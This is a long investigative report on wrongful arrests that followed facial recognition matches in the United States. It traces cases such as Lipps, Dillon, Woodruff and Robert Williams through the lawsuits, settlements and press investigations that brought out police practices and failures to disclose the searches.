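In April and May 2025, a woman with a fake US Army identity card withdrew tens of thousands of dollars from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in West Fargo ran the photograph on the card through Clearview AI, a system that searches billions of pictures collected from the internet. It returned a social media picture of Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. A Fargo detective judged that her face, build and hair matched the suspect's, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*. Nobody from the department contacted her before US marshals arrested her at gunpoint on July 14.

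She was in jail from July 14 to December 24, which is 163 days, or a little over five months. Reported figures range from four months, in Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*, to six months, in her own lawsuit. A Fargo police timeline, published by Coen (2026) in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*, gives her release date as December 23, but her complaint gives December 24. PPC Land explains that the authorities dropped the charges on one day and released her the next.

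She spent the first 108 of those days in Tennessee, where authorities took 98 days to tell North Dakota that she was ready to travel. FindLaw attributes the wait to her attempt to contest extradition. According to her complaint, as described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), Tennessee was resolving alleged probation violations from an earlier, unrelated case. This account is more believable because it could hurt her lawsuit over her detention. Both explanations could be true, and it isn't clear how long Tennessee would have held her without the Fargo warrant.

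In North Dakota, a court set bail at $100,000, which she couldn't pay. According to the police chief, his department did not know until December 5 that she was in the local jail, although the prosecutor's office had known since October 30. On December 12 her lawyer told prosecutors he had evidence that might clear her. The evidence was bank records that showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. The detective interviewed her a week later, and she was released five days after that.

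The records took only minutes to review, but Lipps waited 151 days for the evidence to reach the prosecutor and another 12 for the prosecutor and police to act on it.

The authorities have never fully cleared her. They dismissed the charges without prejudice, saying it was "not definitive" whether she had taken part in the fraud. In September 2026, one of her lawyers said police had still not formally retracted their suspicion (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). Although her case counts as cleared, an employer who looked it up could still wonder whether she was involved.

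The department's account changed after WDAY reported the case in March 2026. Police first said they had used the right safeguards, and about a week later the chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted mistakes, according to Ratanpal (2026). He apologised to the community but not to Lipps, citing the continuing investigation.

Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million on September 15, 2026. She alleges that the detective knew she lived in Tennessee and did not resemble the woman on camera, and that he never told the court the match came from a fake card. According to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026), she also alleges that West Fargo police thought the match alone was too weak to support charges. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that the city denies all her allegations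 and has asked the judge to dismiss the suit permanently. The denial is hard to reconcile with Zibolski's statement in March that there had been "investigative errors" and that police should not have used the facial recognition tool.

### What delayed release

Much of the evidence that could have freed these people existed before their arrests. Kimberlee Williams's Facebook posts placed her in Oklahoma, and the detectives had a record showing that she worked there, but nobody checked where she had been. After an arrest, the accused has to prove an alibi from a cell, where they can't easily get bank statements or call witnesses. Proving an alibi also gets harder with time. Lipps had bank records from about three months before her arrest, but Gatlin had to account for a day eight months earlier.

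An arrest on another state's warrant adds to the wait. A court in the state where the person is held does not normally decide guilt, and the detective who could check an alibi is elsewhere. Richardson spent a month in a North Carolina jail before his transfer to Jacksonville, according to Atlanta Black Star. The evidence that freed Lipps came up only after she had reached North Dakota.

Reid was also arrested far from the crime, but he got out in six days. While he was in jail in Georgia, his family hired a lawyer in Louisiana, the state that had issued the warrant. The lawyer showed photographs and videos of Reid to the sheriff's office there, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Facial recognition wrongly put a Black man in jail. He wants justice*. This took the evidence directly to the people who could withdraw the accusation, which nobody did for Lipps until December. One comparison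 can't prove that the lawyer is why Reid got out sooner, and Lipps also had the Tennessee probation matter to resolve.

Some of the delay came from poor coordination rather than a lack of evidence. Fargo police did not know where their suspect was, and three Maryland counties dealt with the same mistaken identity one after another. If one official had been responsible for telling every agency that relied on a match about new evidence, Kimberlee Williams might have spent two fewer months in jail.

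### What kept the software out of sight

Knowing about the facial recognition search does not guarantee a defendant a quick release. Gatlin's lawyer could argue that the still image was too poor for a search, but the charges ended only after the judge saw the lineup video. Kimberlee Williams, by contrast, learned about the software years after prosecutors had dropped all three cases against her.

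The most direct reason errors were traced to facial recognition late is that police often do not mention the search. The Washington Post found that only seven states had a law explicitly requiring police to disclose it. In Reid's case, a detective's sworn statement cited a source that Reid's lawyer believes was facial recognition. According to the lawsuit, a senior officer told the sheriff in an internal email in January 2023, the month after Reid's release, that staff had been reminded they needed other evidence before seeking a warrant based on facial recognition. The department had evidently traced the arrest to the software, but its sworn account still did not mention it.

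An error usually becomes public only if the wrongly arrested person, a lawyer or a reporter pursues the matter after the case is over. The police have little reason to announce a mistake, and a wrongly arrested person who has just lost a job may want to forget the arrest. The authorities also expunged the records of Kimberlee Williams and Dillon, as they did Nick's in Jacksonville.

Published figures can even include a wrongful arrest before anyone recognises the error. In January 2025, The Washington Post reported that police in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested people in four cases after facial recognition matches, without independent corroboration. One person had pleaded guilty and three cases were pending. Osorio's may have been one of the three, since he was arrested in 2024, his case was dismissed in 2025, and he is suing a Florence detective. If so, the Post had counted his arrest before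 prosecutors accepted that he had not been at the bank.

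## What lawsuits brought out

The ACLU of Maryland counted at least six lawsuits over these arrests by 2024, and Dillon, Lipps and Osorio have sued since. The court files contain police notes, internal emails and sworn testimony, which departments rarely publish.

### From complaint to settlement

A civil suit begins with a complaint, in which the person suing sets out what they say happened. Lawyers use the phrase "upon information and belief" for points they believe but can't yet show. The defendant can then ask the judge to dismiss the suit. In ruling on that request, the judge assumes that what the complaint says happened is true and decides only whether it would break the law.

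If the suit survives, legal discovery follows. Each side must hand over relevant documents, and lawyers can question witnesses under oath in depositions and subpoena records from people outside the case. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, which a judge can grant if the evidence leaves no real dispute about any fact that matters. At any point the two sides can settle, usually for money and often without the defendant admitting anything.

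The law on false arrest also affects what lawyers look for. A judge's warrant normally protects the officer who asked for it. To overcome that protection, the plaintiff has to show that the officer knowingly or recklessly misled the judge, and that the warrant depended on it. To decide the second point, the court removes the false statements, adds what the officer left out, and asks whether the corrected application would still have shown probable cause. These suits therefore reveal much more about what officers knew than about how accurate the software is.

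### Robert Dillon and the photograph of a screen

Dillon's lawyers built their case around information the judge did not see. The suit is at an early stage, and the account in *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach First Amended Complaint* (2026) consists of allegations.

In November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach tried to get a girl under twelve to leave with him. An officer who came for the security footage used his phone to photograph it on a computer screen. Dillon alleges that police used these photographs for the search instead of the video file. If so, the image they searched with had glare from the screen and less detail than the video, in addition to the camera's own faults. The man's face was also partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

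A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search and reported the "93% match". The investigating officer phoned Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon says he told the officer that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that a scar ran from his hairline to his nose. The officer replied that he was convinced it was Dillon. Dillon then called his local police and the Jacksonville Beach police, and people at both departments told him it sounded like a hoax or a scam. He heard nothing more for eight months, until a deputy came to arrest him.

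Meanwhile, the restaurant's manager had picked Dillon's photograph from a lineup and written that she was 100 percent sure. She had been busy that night and had not followed the man's conversation with the girl. Nobody showed the girl the photographs. Two days after the lineup, an analyst checked the county's licence plate readers and found no record of either of Dillon's vehicles around the date of the crime. The case file then has no entries for six months, until the officer asked for a warrant.

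According to the complaint, the officer's warrant application included the 93 percent figure and the manager's choice, but not her remark that the man was a regular customer or the fact that Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. The officer also left out the phone call, the plate reader search, the poor quality of the image and his department's rule that a facial recognition search produces only a lead.

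Some of these allegations have better support than others. Dillon's lawyers quote the officer's notes and the warrant application, so the defendants would struggle to dispute what those documents contain. The account of the phone call rests on Dillon's memory, because the officer allegedly kept no record of it. His lawyers make two important claims only on information and belief: that the software searched the photographs of the screen, and that the sergeant sent the result without any warning about its limits. Legal discovery could easily settle the second claim, since the sergeant replied by email.

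Some of the omitted facts were also stronger evidence than others. Plate readers record only the cars that pass them, and a suspect can travel in someone else's car, so the empty search was weak evidence of innocence. The manager's remark was much stronger evidence, because a man who lives five hours away is unlikely to be a regular at a fast-food restaurant. The officer needed no further enquiries to see the problem.

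The original *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) also named as a defendant the sheriff of Pinellas County, whose office runs the FACES system. The amended version, filed about a month later, does not name the sheriff, so Dillon's lawyers would probably now need a subpoena to get that office's records of the search.

### An early ruling for Alain Vizcay Osorio

In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's suit against Ryan Kilmer, the detective in Florence, Kentucky. According to ID Tech, the judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw good reason to think Kilmer would not have obtained the warrant if he had fully explained how he settled on Osorio.

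A man had tried to cash a fake check at a Florence bank in August 2024. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man*, a newsletter article by Uniting Now (2026), reports that Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through facial recognition software. The search returned an old booking photograph of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man. The lawsuit doesn't explain why Kilmer chose Osorio. If this account is right, the search result contained a warning, because at least one of the two matches had to be wrong.

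Meredith decided that Osorio has a case if this happened, but he has not found that any of it did. He also refused, for now, to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier law had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and legal discovery may show that he had other evidence.

### What a Reno officer said was normal

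Jason Killinger's lawsuit has reached the stage of sworn testimony. Killinger, a UPS driver, stopped at the Peppermill casino in Reno on a break in September 2023. The casino told police that its facial recognition software had identified him as a man banned months earlier for sleeping there, according to *Killinger v. Jager Complaint* (2026).

Killinger showed valid identification in his own name, which was the best evidence of the mistake, but Officer Richard Jager took it as a sign that Killinger was hiding who he was and arrested him for trespassing. Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability* quotes body-camera video in which Jager told Killinger that the software gave a "100% match" and that a reasonable person would conclude he was one man with two IDs in different names.

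Jager testified in his deposition that Reno police customarily accepted facial recognition matches from reputable businesses as identification, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The article also reports that he has since taken a training session and would not make the same decision again. He had no training in the technology when he made it, according to This Is Reno (2026).

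If Jager's testimony is accurate, Killinger's arrest followed normal practice, and Reno police may have arrested other people in the same way. Jager had a reason to say this, because an officer who followed custom looks less to blame than one who made his own mistake. His superiors might also describe the custom differently. But he testified under oath, and other officers' records can confirm or contradict his account.

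Killinger at first sued only Jager. A city is liable in such cases only if its own policy or custom caused the violation, so testimony about a custom was important. In late March 2026, Judge Miranda Du allowed Killinger to add the city as a defendant, but she did not rule that the custom existed. His lawyers can now investigate how the whole department used such matches, which they had less reason to do when one officer was the only defendant. The casino settled with Killinger separately.

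### Porcha Woodruff's arrest and failed suit

Woodruff lost her lawsuit, but it produced one of the most detailed public accounts of how a false match led to an arrest. Most of what follows comes from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). In it, Judge Judith Levy drew on police records and the deposition of LaShauntia Oliver, the Detroit officer Woodruff sued.

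On January 29, 2023, a man told Detroit police that someone had taken his car at gunpoint. He said he had spent part of that day with a woman he didn't know. When he dropped her off, she got into another vehicle, and the robber came out of that vehicle. The next day, a woman handed in his stolen phone at a gas station, where a security camera filmed her. Oliver sent stills from the video to the department's intelligence unit for a facial recognition search. The stills were not high-definition, and the woman's hat hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline.

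The search returned 73 candidates. An investigator chose Woodruff, an analyst reviewed his choice, and a manager confirmed it. On the same day, police caught a man driving the stolen car. When they showed him a picture of the woman, he said her first name was Trinidad and that they were friends on Facebook. The victim also told Oliver her name was Trinidad. So before police put Woodruff's photograph in a lineup, two people who had met the woman had given them a different name.

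The victim saw the lineup on February 3 and picked Woodruff, whose photograph was a mugshot from 2015. He said he had spent several hours with the woman, which must have made his choice look reliable. Oliver wrote the warrant request the next day. A police captain approved it, a prosecutor authorised it and a magistrate signed it.

A separate team arrested Woodruff at home on February 16, while she was getting her children ready for school. When Oliver saw her at the detention centre, she realised at once that police had the wrong person. Unlike the woman in the video, Woodruff was eight months pregnant and had a large rose tattoo on her right arm.

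Oliver testified that she told her superior, who instructed her to ask about Woodruff's alibi without pressing her too much. She also said she could not simply ignore a valid warrant. She tried and failed to reach the prosecutor. That afternoon she told the magistrate, who replied that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the case. Woodruff got out on bond that evening after about ten hours in custody (Michigan Public, 2025). She went straight to hospital, where staff treated her for contractions.

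Oliver kept Woodruff's phone until the next day, saying she wanted to "clear her even more". Her application for Woodruff's phone records did not mention the pregnancy or the tattoo. She said she had told the prosecutor about the mistake the morning after the arrest, but a different prosecutor at a hearing on February 27 knew nothing about it. Prosecutors dropped the charges on March 7, nineteen days after the officer in charge recognised the error.

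This account depends heavily on Oliver, who had an interest in showing that she had tried to help. But parts of it reflect badly on her and her department, which makes those parts easier to believe. Without her deposition, the public would probably not know that a police officer had spotted the mistake before any lawyer presented an alibi.

Woodruff argued that police should have investigated more before asking for a warrant, since Oliver could have driven fifteen minutes to her house and seen that she was pregnant. Levy answered that a court judges a warrant by what the application contains, and that Woodruff had cited no law requiring officers to look for evidence of innocence when they know of none. Under this approach, an officer who checks an alibi and hides the result is in more legal trouble than one who never checks. This helps Dillon's lawyers, because the officer in his case did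 order a plate reader search.

Of Woodruff's arguments, the one about a tattoo came closest to succeeding. Oliver had read a criminal history report that listed a tattoo on Woodruff's upper right arm, and she had seen none on the woman in the video. She left this discrepancy out of the warrant request. Levy thought the omission might have been negligent, but did not find it reckless or important enough to undermine the warrant, since the tattoo could have been small, faded or out of view. That reading is defensible, but the discrepancy might still have made a careful reader of the file doubt the match.

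The ACLU made a broader argument in a brief that it describes in *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2024), saying that the false match had tainted the lineup, so police never had probable cause. Woodruff's side told the judge that it was not adopting this argument, so Levy did not rule on it, although she called the ACLU's points about the technology compelling. The ruling therefore does not establish that a facial recognition match and a lineup are enough for an arrest. Levy added that Oliver would probably have had qualified immunity anyway, because nobody had cited an earlier case that would have warned her.

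Woodruff's lawyer, Ivan Land, said he was shocked by the decision and planned to appeal, according to Insurance Journal (2025). He also said Detroit had offered to settle before the ruling, but the two sides had not agreed.

The suit had one clear effect before any judge ruled on it. In August 2023, about a week after she filed it, the city acknowledged at a briefing held by Detroit's police chief that including a lookalike can taint a lineup. The department later banned officers from seeking an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a lineup.

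### What Louisiana paid to settle

Reid sued in September 2023 over his arrest on a Louisiana warrant. In May 2025, he accepted $200,000 from the Jefferson Parish Sheriff's Office, which admitted no fault. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that the match came from Clearview AI and that a detective in Baton Rouge then used it for a second warrant over a similar theft.

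The first detective's sworn application referred to a "credible source" and did not mention facial recognition. He also wrote that Reid's photograph from the motor vehicle department appeared to match the man on camera (Thanawala, 2023, *AI facial recognition tech leads to wave of lawsuits from Black plaintiffs*). A judge could have read this as an informant's tip that the detective had then checked. Reid's lawyers said the man in the video was considerably heavier and lacked a mole that Reid has.

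The sheriff's office had obtained warrants for two other people over the same theft, and it later withdrew them. The applications for those warrants also cited a credible source without mentioning facial recognition, and the same judge signed all three warrants. Neither person appears in the ACLU's count of wrongful arrests. It isn't clear whether police arrested them or whether facial recognition software had identified them, but the identical wording in the applications is a good reason to investigate.

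Because Reid's case settled, no court will decide in it whether the detective misled the judge. The wording of the application is on record, and Reid's phone records placed him in Georgia, but it is still unclear whether the detective meant to hide the use of the software or just used a stock phrase.

### What Detroit agreed to change

Robert Williams's suit over his 2020 arrest has produced the most far-reaching result so far. He filed it in April 2021, and the court closed it on June 28, 2024 (Acker and O'Hara, 2023, *Williams v. City of Detroit*). Detroit paid him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The parties blacked out the financial terms in the court's copy of the agreement, but the city council had approved the sum in May (MIRS, *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*).

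The ACLU, which represented Williams together with law students from the University of Michigan, concludes in *Williams v. City of Detroit* that legal discovery in his case and the arrests that followed made it obvious that the department had no policy on facial recognition when it used the match and had not trained officers in the risks. The city admitted no liability, so this is the winning side's reading of the evidence.

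The agreement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), places two main limits on Detroit police. They may not seek an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a lineup, and they may not hold a lineup without an independent and reliable reason to suspect the person. Under the first rule, police could not have sought a warrant for Woodruff based only on the lead and the victim's lineup choice.

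Several other terms address particular failures in Williams's case. The security contractor who identified him had only watched the video, and police must now show lineups only to eyewitnesses. Someone had told her about the match, and officers may no longer tell witnesses about one. The officer running the lineup must not know which photograph shows the suspect, and the lineup can't include the photograph that the search returned.

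Examiners' reports must now also include the probe image and list its faults, such as poor light or a turned head. They must give the number of other photographs of the matched person in the database and the date of each. In Williams's case, this would have drawn attention to the newer licence photograph that the search had apparently failed to match. Officers must attach the report to any warrant request, so a judge no longer has to rely on a detective's description of the search.

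The agreement also gave the department's civil rights division 180 days to review old cases. The division had to go through the log of facial recognition requests and find every arrest or warrant that followed a lead between February 2017 and August 10, 2023. For each one, auditors had to check whether police had held a lineup and whether they had any independent evidence. If police had no independent evidence, the department had to notify the prosecutor.

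The audit could identify more people than any individual lawsuit could because it began with the searches. It could find people who never complained, never learned about the software or pleaded guilty. But the department was checking its own work, and the clause requires it to tell only the prosecutor. The department does not have to tell the person it arrested or publish the results.

The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028. Until then, the department can't propose weakening the new protections and has to show the ACLU any changes it wants to make to the two policies. After that, a new police chief could ask the city's police board to relax them.

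### What legal discovery can't reach

A lawsuit can force people to hand over a record only if somebody made one. After two years of litigation, Woodruff's case contained no evidence of how the investigator had narrowed a list of 73 lookalikes to one suspect. Oliver's expert witness described the examiners' FBI training but did not explain the choice of candidate.

Even ordinary documents can be hard to get. At a hearing in April 2025, Levy pointed out that the file contained two versions of the warrant request and that nothing showed which one the magistrate had signed. Oliver's lawyers had obtained the signed warrant through a subpoena more than a year earlier, but confirming which request was final took another round of filings.

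A plaintiff's claims also limit what evidence the lawyers can seek. Killinger's lawyers can examine the whole department's practice because the city is now a defendant. Woodruff's side agreed to drop Detroit from her suit in November 2024, and the case then concerned only Oliver's actions. Neither court examined how often the software picks out the wrong person.

Many people can't or don't sue. A claim for malicious prosecution requires that the criminal case ended in the plaintiff's favour, which rules out anyone whose guilty plea still stands. Kimberlee Williams learned about the facial recognition software too late to bring a claim. Others can't find a lawyer or don't want their arrest in the news again.

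The suits that do go ahead are slow. Reid's took 20 months and Robert Williams's more than three years. Michael Oliver sued in 2020 and settled in August 2024, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*. An agency that relied on lawsuits to learn of its errors could repeat them for years before it had to respond.

Defendants in criminal cases sometimes get testimony sooner. In a Cleveland murder case, police testified that a Clearview search had returned several possible matches, although they had not mentioned the search when they applied for a warrant. The ACLU of Ohio describes the case in *ACLU Ohio Files Amicus Brief*. The fact that police concealed the match does not show whether it was accurate. Criminal defendants can't count on getting such details, though, as Lynch's case in Jacksonville showed.

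Settlements also make it harder for later plaintiffs to win. Qualified immunity depends largely on whether earlier rulings made it clear that an officer's conduct was illegal, and a settlement produces no such ruling. Williams, Oliver and Reid all settled, which left Woodruff few decisions to cite, and Levy noted that nobody had found one that fitted her case.

Meredith's ruling for Osorio is therefore useful beyond Kentucky, but other courts don't have to follow it because it comes from a trial court. It also concerns an alleged arrest on a match alone, whereas Woodruff's arrest followed a match and a witness's choice from a lineup. The same federal appeals court covers Michigan and Kentucky, so a decision there on whether a lineup can make up for the lack of other evidence supporting a match would bind judges in both states.

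## What reporters and public records brought out

Robert Williams's arrest was in the national news about ten months before he sued Detroit. Reporters can look into an arrest that nobody has sued over, even if the deadline for suing has passed or the arrested person has pleaded guilty. But they can't make anyone testify, and they see only the files that police departments release or someone else gives them.

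### How the first American case reached a newspaper

After the arrest, Williams's family called defence lawyers. Most assumed he was guilty and quoted about $7,000 to represent him, according to Kashmir Hill's New York Times article *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020). His wife, Melissa, also tweeted at the ACLU of Michigan, which was already warning about facial recognition and immediately took an interest.

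On June 24, 2020, the ACLU filed a complaint with the city, Hill published her article, and The Washington Post ran an opinion piece by Williams. The timing suggests that the ACLU brought the case to Hill, though she doesn't say so in her article. She already knew the subject well. *Your Face Belongs to Us* (Hendrix, 2023) recounts how a tip in 2019 led her to Clearview AI, a company few people would talk about. In January 2020, the month of Williams's arrest, the Times published what she found.

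Williams's story might easily have stayed private. He knew about the software only because an officer mentioned it, and his wife happened to think of the ACLU. His boss advised him not to tell anyone at work, and he hadn't told his mother because he found the arrest humiliating.

Hill also questioned the companies behind the software. Todd Pastorini, a general manager at DataWorks, was surprised to hear how police had used the match and said it sounded "thin all the way around". He told her that DataWorks tests other firms' algorithms on poor pictures of people it knows are in a database, but does not formally measure the algorithms' accuracy. Brendan Klare runs Rank One Computing, which supplied part of Michigan's system. He doubted that a contractor who had only watched the video counted as an eyewitness. Detroit accepted that point four years later, in its settlement with Williams.

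Before the article came out, the prosecutors' spokeswoman told Hill that a second witness had been in the shop, and that the office would decide whether to bring charges again if that person made an identification. After publication, the county prosecutor, Kym Worthy, apologised and said Williams could have the case and his fingerprint data expunged. The prosecutors cited no new evidence, so the publicity probably led them to change their position.

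A few weeks later, the Detroit Free Press reported Michael Oliver's arrest, which came six months before Williams's. Hill's story may have helped, since a published case gives reporters and lawyers a reason to look again at older cases.

### Searches that defendants never heard about

Williams found out about the search by accident, but his case alone couldn't show whether that was usual. For The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), reporters spent six months requesting internal records from more than 100 police departments that had publicly indicated they used facial recognition to identify suspects. More than 40 supplied data, and 30 of those also supplied incident reports and arrest warrants. The records came from 15 states and covered more than 1,000 investigations over four years.

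The reporters then searched the public court records in each case for any mention of the software. They also contacted the defendants or lawyers they could find. The vast majority of the people they reached did not know that police had used facial recognition.

In their reports, police often gave another explanation for how they had found a suspect. In Evansville, Indiana, police wrote that they had recognised a man by his tattooed arms, long hair and earlier booking photographs. In Pflugerville, Texas, they credited the "utilization of investigative databases" with identifying another man. Internal records showed that facial recognition had helped identify both men. In Coral Springs, Florida, every search result came with the message "Please do not document this investigative lead".

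Five departments defended their silence about facial recognition searches. A Pflugerville spokeswoman said detectives use many tools and do not list each one in a report. Other departments argued that they have no duty to mention a match because they never arrest anyone on a match alone. That argument would be fair if the match only pointed police to stronger evidence, such as stolen goods in the suspect's home, but it is much weaker when the other evidence is a lineup. A defendant who doesn't know about the search can't argue that the software led police to show the witness a lookalike.

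Clearview's contracts may give officers another reason not to mention the search. Several contracts the reporters obtained do not permit police to use Clearview's results as evidence in court or in any court filing.

American prosecutors must give the defence any information that would help prove innocence or undermine a witness, but courts disagree on whether this covers facial recognition. Even when a court rules that it does, the defence may not get the information. Francisco Arteaga, whom prosecutors in New Jersey accused of armed robbery, won the right to details of the search that had helped identify him. The NYPD, which had run the search, declined to provide them, and prosecutors reduced the charges. By then Arteaga had spent four years in jail awaiting trial. He pleaded guilty to second-degree robbery because, he said, he wanted to get back to his two children. He still maintains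 his innocence. Nobody has shown that the match was wrong, and the plea makes it less likely that anyone will check.

Disclosure seems feasible. Police in Arvada, Colorado, gave the reporters documents showing that they had disclosed every use of facial recognition since a state law began requiring it in 2022.

Miami police kept the most revealing records, logging 2,500 facial recognition searches over about four years from 2020. The cases in which they ran these searches led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions. Only about one in 16 of the people arrested had learned that police used the software. The county's chief public defender did not know which of his clients had been arrested in these cases until the reporters showed him a list.

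The one-in-16 figure is rough, partly because the reporters couldn't reach everyone. Miami police also sometimes used the software to find the social media accounts of someone they had already identified, and the department did not say how often. In some cases marked "Positive ID", the victim had known the suspect. But even if half of the 186 arrests were cases like these, and all of the dozen or so people who knew about the software were in the other half, police would still have told only about one in eight of the people they had used it to identify.

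Armando Aguilar, an assistant chief, told a congressional panel in January 2024 that Miami's police department was the first to be completely transparent about facial recognition. In July, after seeing the findings, he acknowledged that officers may not always have told prosecutors when they used it. The state attorney, Katherine Fernandez Rundle, said police had not informed her office in the vast majority of cases. The police and her office both promised clearer disclosure, but her office would not commit to reviewing the 186 old cases.

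More than 50 of the 186 arrests had led to convictions, so as many as 135 had not. Some of those cases may still have been open, and others may have collapsed because a witness would not testify. A review could have found out how many of the people arrested were innocent, and whether any of those convicted were. Prosecutors had the names and the legal powers to do one, while the reporters had to rely on public files and people willing to talk to them.

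### Eight known errors and 75 departments

In January 2025, The Washington Post examined whether police had looked for other evidence before making an arrest. Its reporters used contracts, news stories and records requests to identify 75 departments with facial recognition. Forty shared records of cases that had led to arrests, but 17 of those gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Of the remaining 23 departments, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime.

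Fifteen out of 23 is nearly two-thirds, but departments with usable records may differ from the rest. The share among all 75 would be 20 percent if the other 52 always found independent evidence first, and 89 percent if each of them failed to at least once. Clearview has told potential investors that 3,100 police departments use its tools, so the 75 are also a small part of the total.

The missing departments could move the figure in either direction. The sample may look better than average if departments that know their files look bad refuse requests, or if those that keep good records and hand them over are more careful than most. But reporters may also have heard more about departments that were already in trouble, which would make the sample look worse. Some searches may not appear in a department's own records. The Post found that police in Austin and San Francisco, where local law bans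 the technology, asked neighbouring agencies to run searches for them.

Many of the people arrested without independent evidence may have been guilty, so these arrests don't prove that the 15 departments made errors. For proven errors, the reporters turned to the eight wrongful arrests they knew of. News outlets had already covered the arrests of Parks, Oliver, Robert Williams, Sawyer, Reid and Woodruff. The other two were those of Christopher Gatlin and Jason Vernau. Prosecutors gave the reporters the documents on Vernau, the bank customer whom the software had correctly identified but who had nothing to do with the fraud.

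*Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that police did not check alibis in six of the eight cases and failed to collect key evidence in five. They ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three cases and contradictory evidence in two. In six cases, they relied on what the Post called problematic witness statements. Most of the eight cases involved more than one failure.

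These failures show where police could have prevented the eight arrests, but they don't show that facial recognition made police careless. To show that, one would need to know how often the same departments fail to check alibis when a suspect's name comes from a tip or a fingerprint. Unchecked alibis are also probably more common among the eight than among all the people police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition search, because an alibi helps an innocent person get the charges dropped.

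Seven of the eight people are Black, which civil liberties groups regard as worrying evidence of racial bias in the technology. The pattern could also have other causes. Lazzaro cites 2020 ACLU research that found Black people are more likely to be arrested for minor crimes, so their photographs are more likely to be in mugshot galleries, and that police cameras are disproportionately common in Black and brown neighbourhoods. Either could lead to more wrongful arrests of Black people even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. Eight cases are far too few to separate these causes from biased software.

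Dividing the eight errors by the 1,000 investigations would also give a misleading failure rate of less than 1 percent. The eight errors come from across the country and go back to 2019, and reporters did not find them by checking a sample of searches. The 1,000 investigations come from the 30 departments that released case files. Nobody checked those files to establish who was innocent, and a file on a wrong match can look like any other until somebody proves an alibi.

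Interviews and court records added details about the eight. Sawyer told the reporters that his wife drove 90 miles to confront a probation officer who, under pressure from police, had wrongly confirmed him as the attacker. The officer apologised and withdrew the identification. In a 2023 deposition that the reporters read, the state examiner who picked Robert Williams from hundreds of candidates testified, "I loved his facial hair growth pattern." In Parks's case, the reporters found no indication that anyone had ever charged the man whose DNA and fingerprints matched the evidence.

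### "Nick" and the missing file

National newspapers can compare departments, but some cases surface only because a local reporter obtains one file. Payne's investigation into the case of the man called Nick appeared in the Florida Trib, a state news site, on September 28, 2026, and the next day on the website of WLRN, a public radio station. Jacksonville deputies arrested Nick, who is 38, in a sting aimed at people who solicit children online.

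A person wrongly accused of such a crime has strong reasons to stay out of the news, even after the case is over. The Trib did not publish Nick's full name, but he and his family gave its reporters an interview at their home. In October, Webster-Bass phoned the lead officer, who had arrested and interrogated Nick, for a follow-up story. The officer said she was not speaking to anyone about the case.

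The reporting also drew on the police report that had escaped expungement. If the authorities had fully followed the judge's order, the sheriff's office could have honestly given a reporter who asked all its records of wrongful facial recognition arrests without including Nick's. Expungement can remove records of wrongful arrests, while correct matches that end in convictions stay on file, so over time the technology looks more accurate than it is.

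Innocent people shouldn't have to keep an arrest on their record to help researchers. A department could instead keep an anonymous entry with the date of the search, the quality of the image and the reason the match was wrong. Without such entries, what the public learns depends on timing. Action News Jax described a police report on Robert Dillon's arrest while the state attorney's office was saying that the arrest would be wiped from his record. The station had reported the case before he sued, according to its article *Southwest Florida man sues Jacksonville police after AI-error leads to arrest* (2026).

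Action News Jax also broke the story of Jalil Richardson, so two local newsrooms have uncovered three cases involving the Jacksonville sheriff's facial recognition. That may mean the office makes unusually many mistakes, but it may also mean that Jacksonville has reporters who know what to ask for. A city with the same error rate but no such reporters would have no known cases and would look safer.

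### Who compiles the lists

Reporters mostly publish cases one at a time, and the ACLU has done much of the counting. The ACLU is not a neutral party. It represented Robert Williams and represents Dillon, and it said in its complaint over Williams's arrest that Detroit police should stop using facial recognition as an investigative tool. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* uses the list to argue that it is "now impossible to ignore the dangers" of police use. The ACLU gave its count of fifteen in a press release announcing Dillon's lawsuit.

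This interest has some advantages. An organisation that wants to find errors will keep looking for them, and people who have been wrongly arrested have a reason to contact it, as Melissa Williams did. The ACLU's list also gives names and places that others can check, and police lawyers would quickly point out anyone on it who was guilty. The ACLU left out Vernau, whom the Post included, although adding him would have raised its total.

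The ACLU's interest is more likely to affect how it describes a case than whether the case is real. According to the police report that Action News Jax described, two witnesses picked Dillon from a set of photographs. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* quotes the ACLU as saying that police got their warrant using only the match and one restaurant employee's identification. Both accounts could be accurate if the officer told the judge about only one witness. But someone who read only the ACLU's statement would think the case against Dillon was weaker than the police report suggests.

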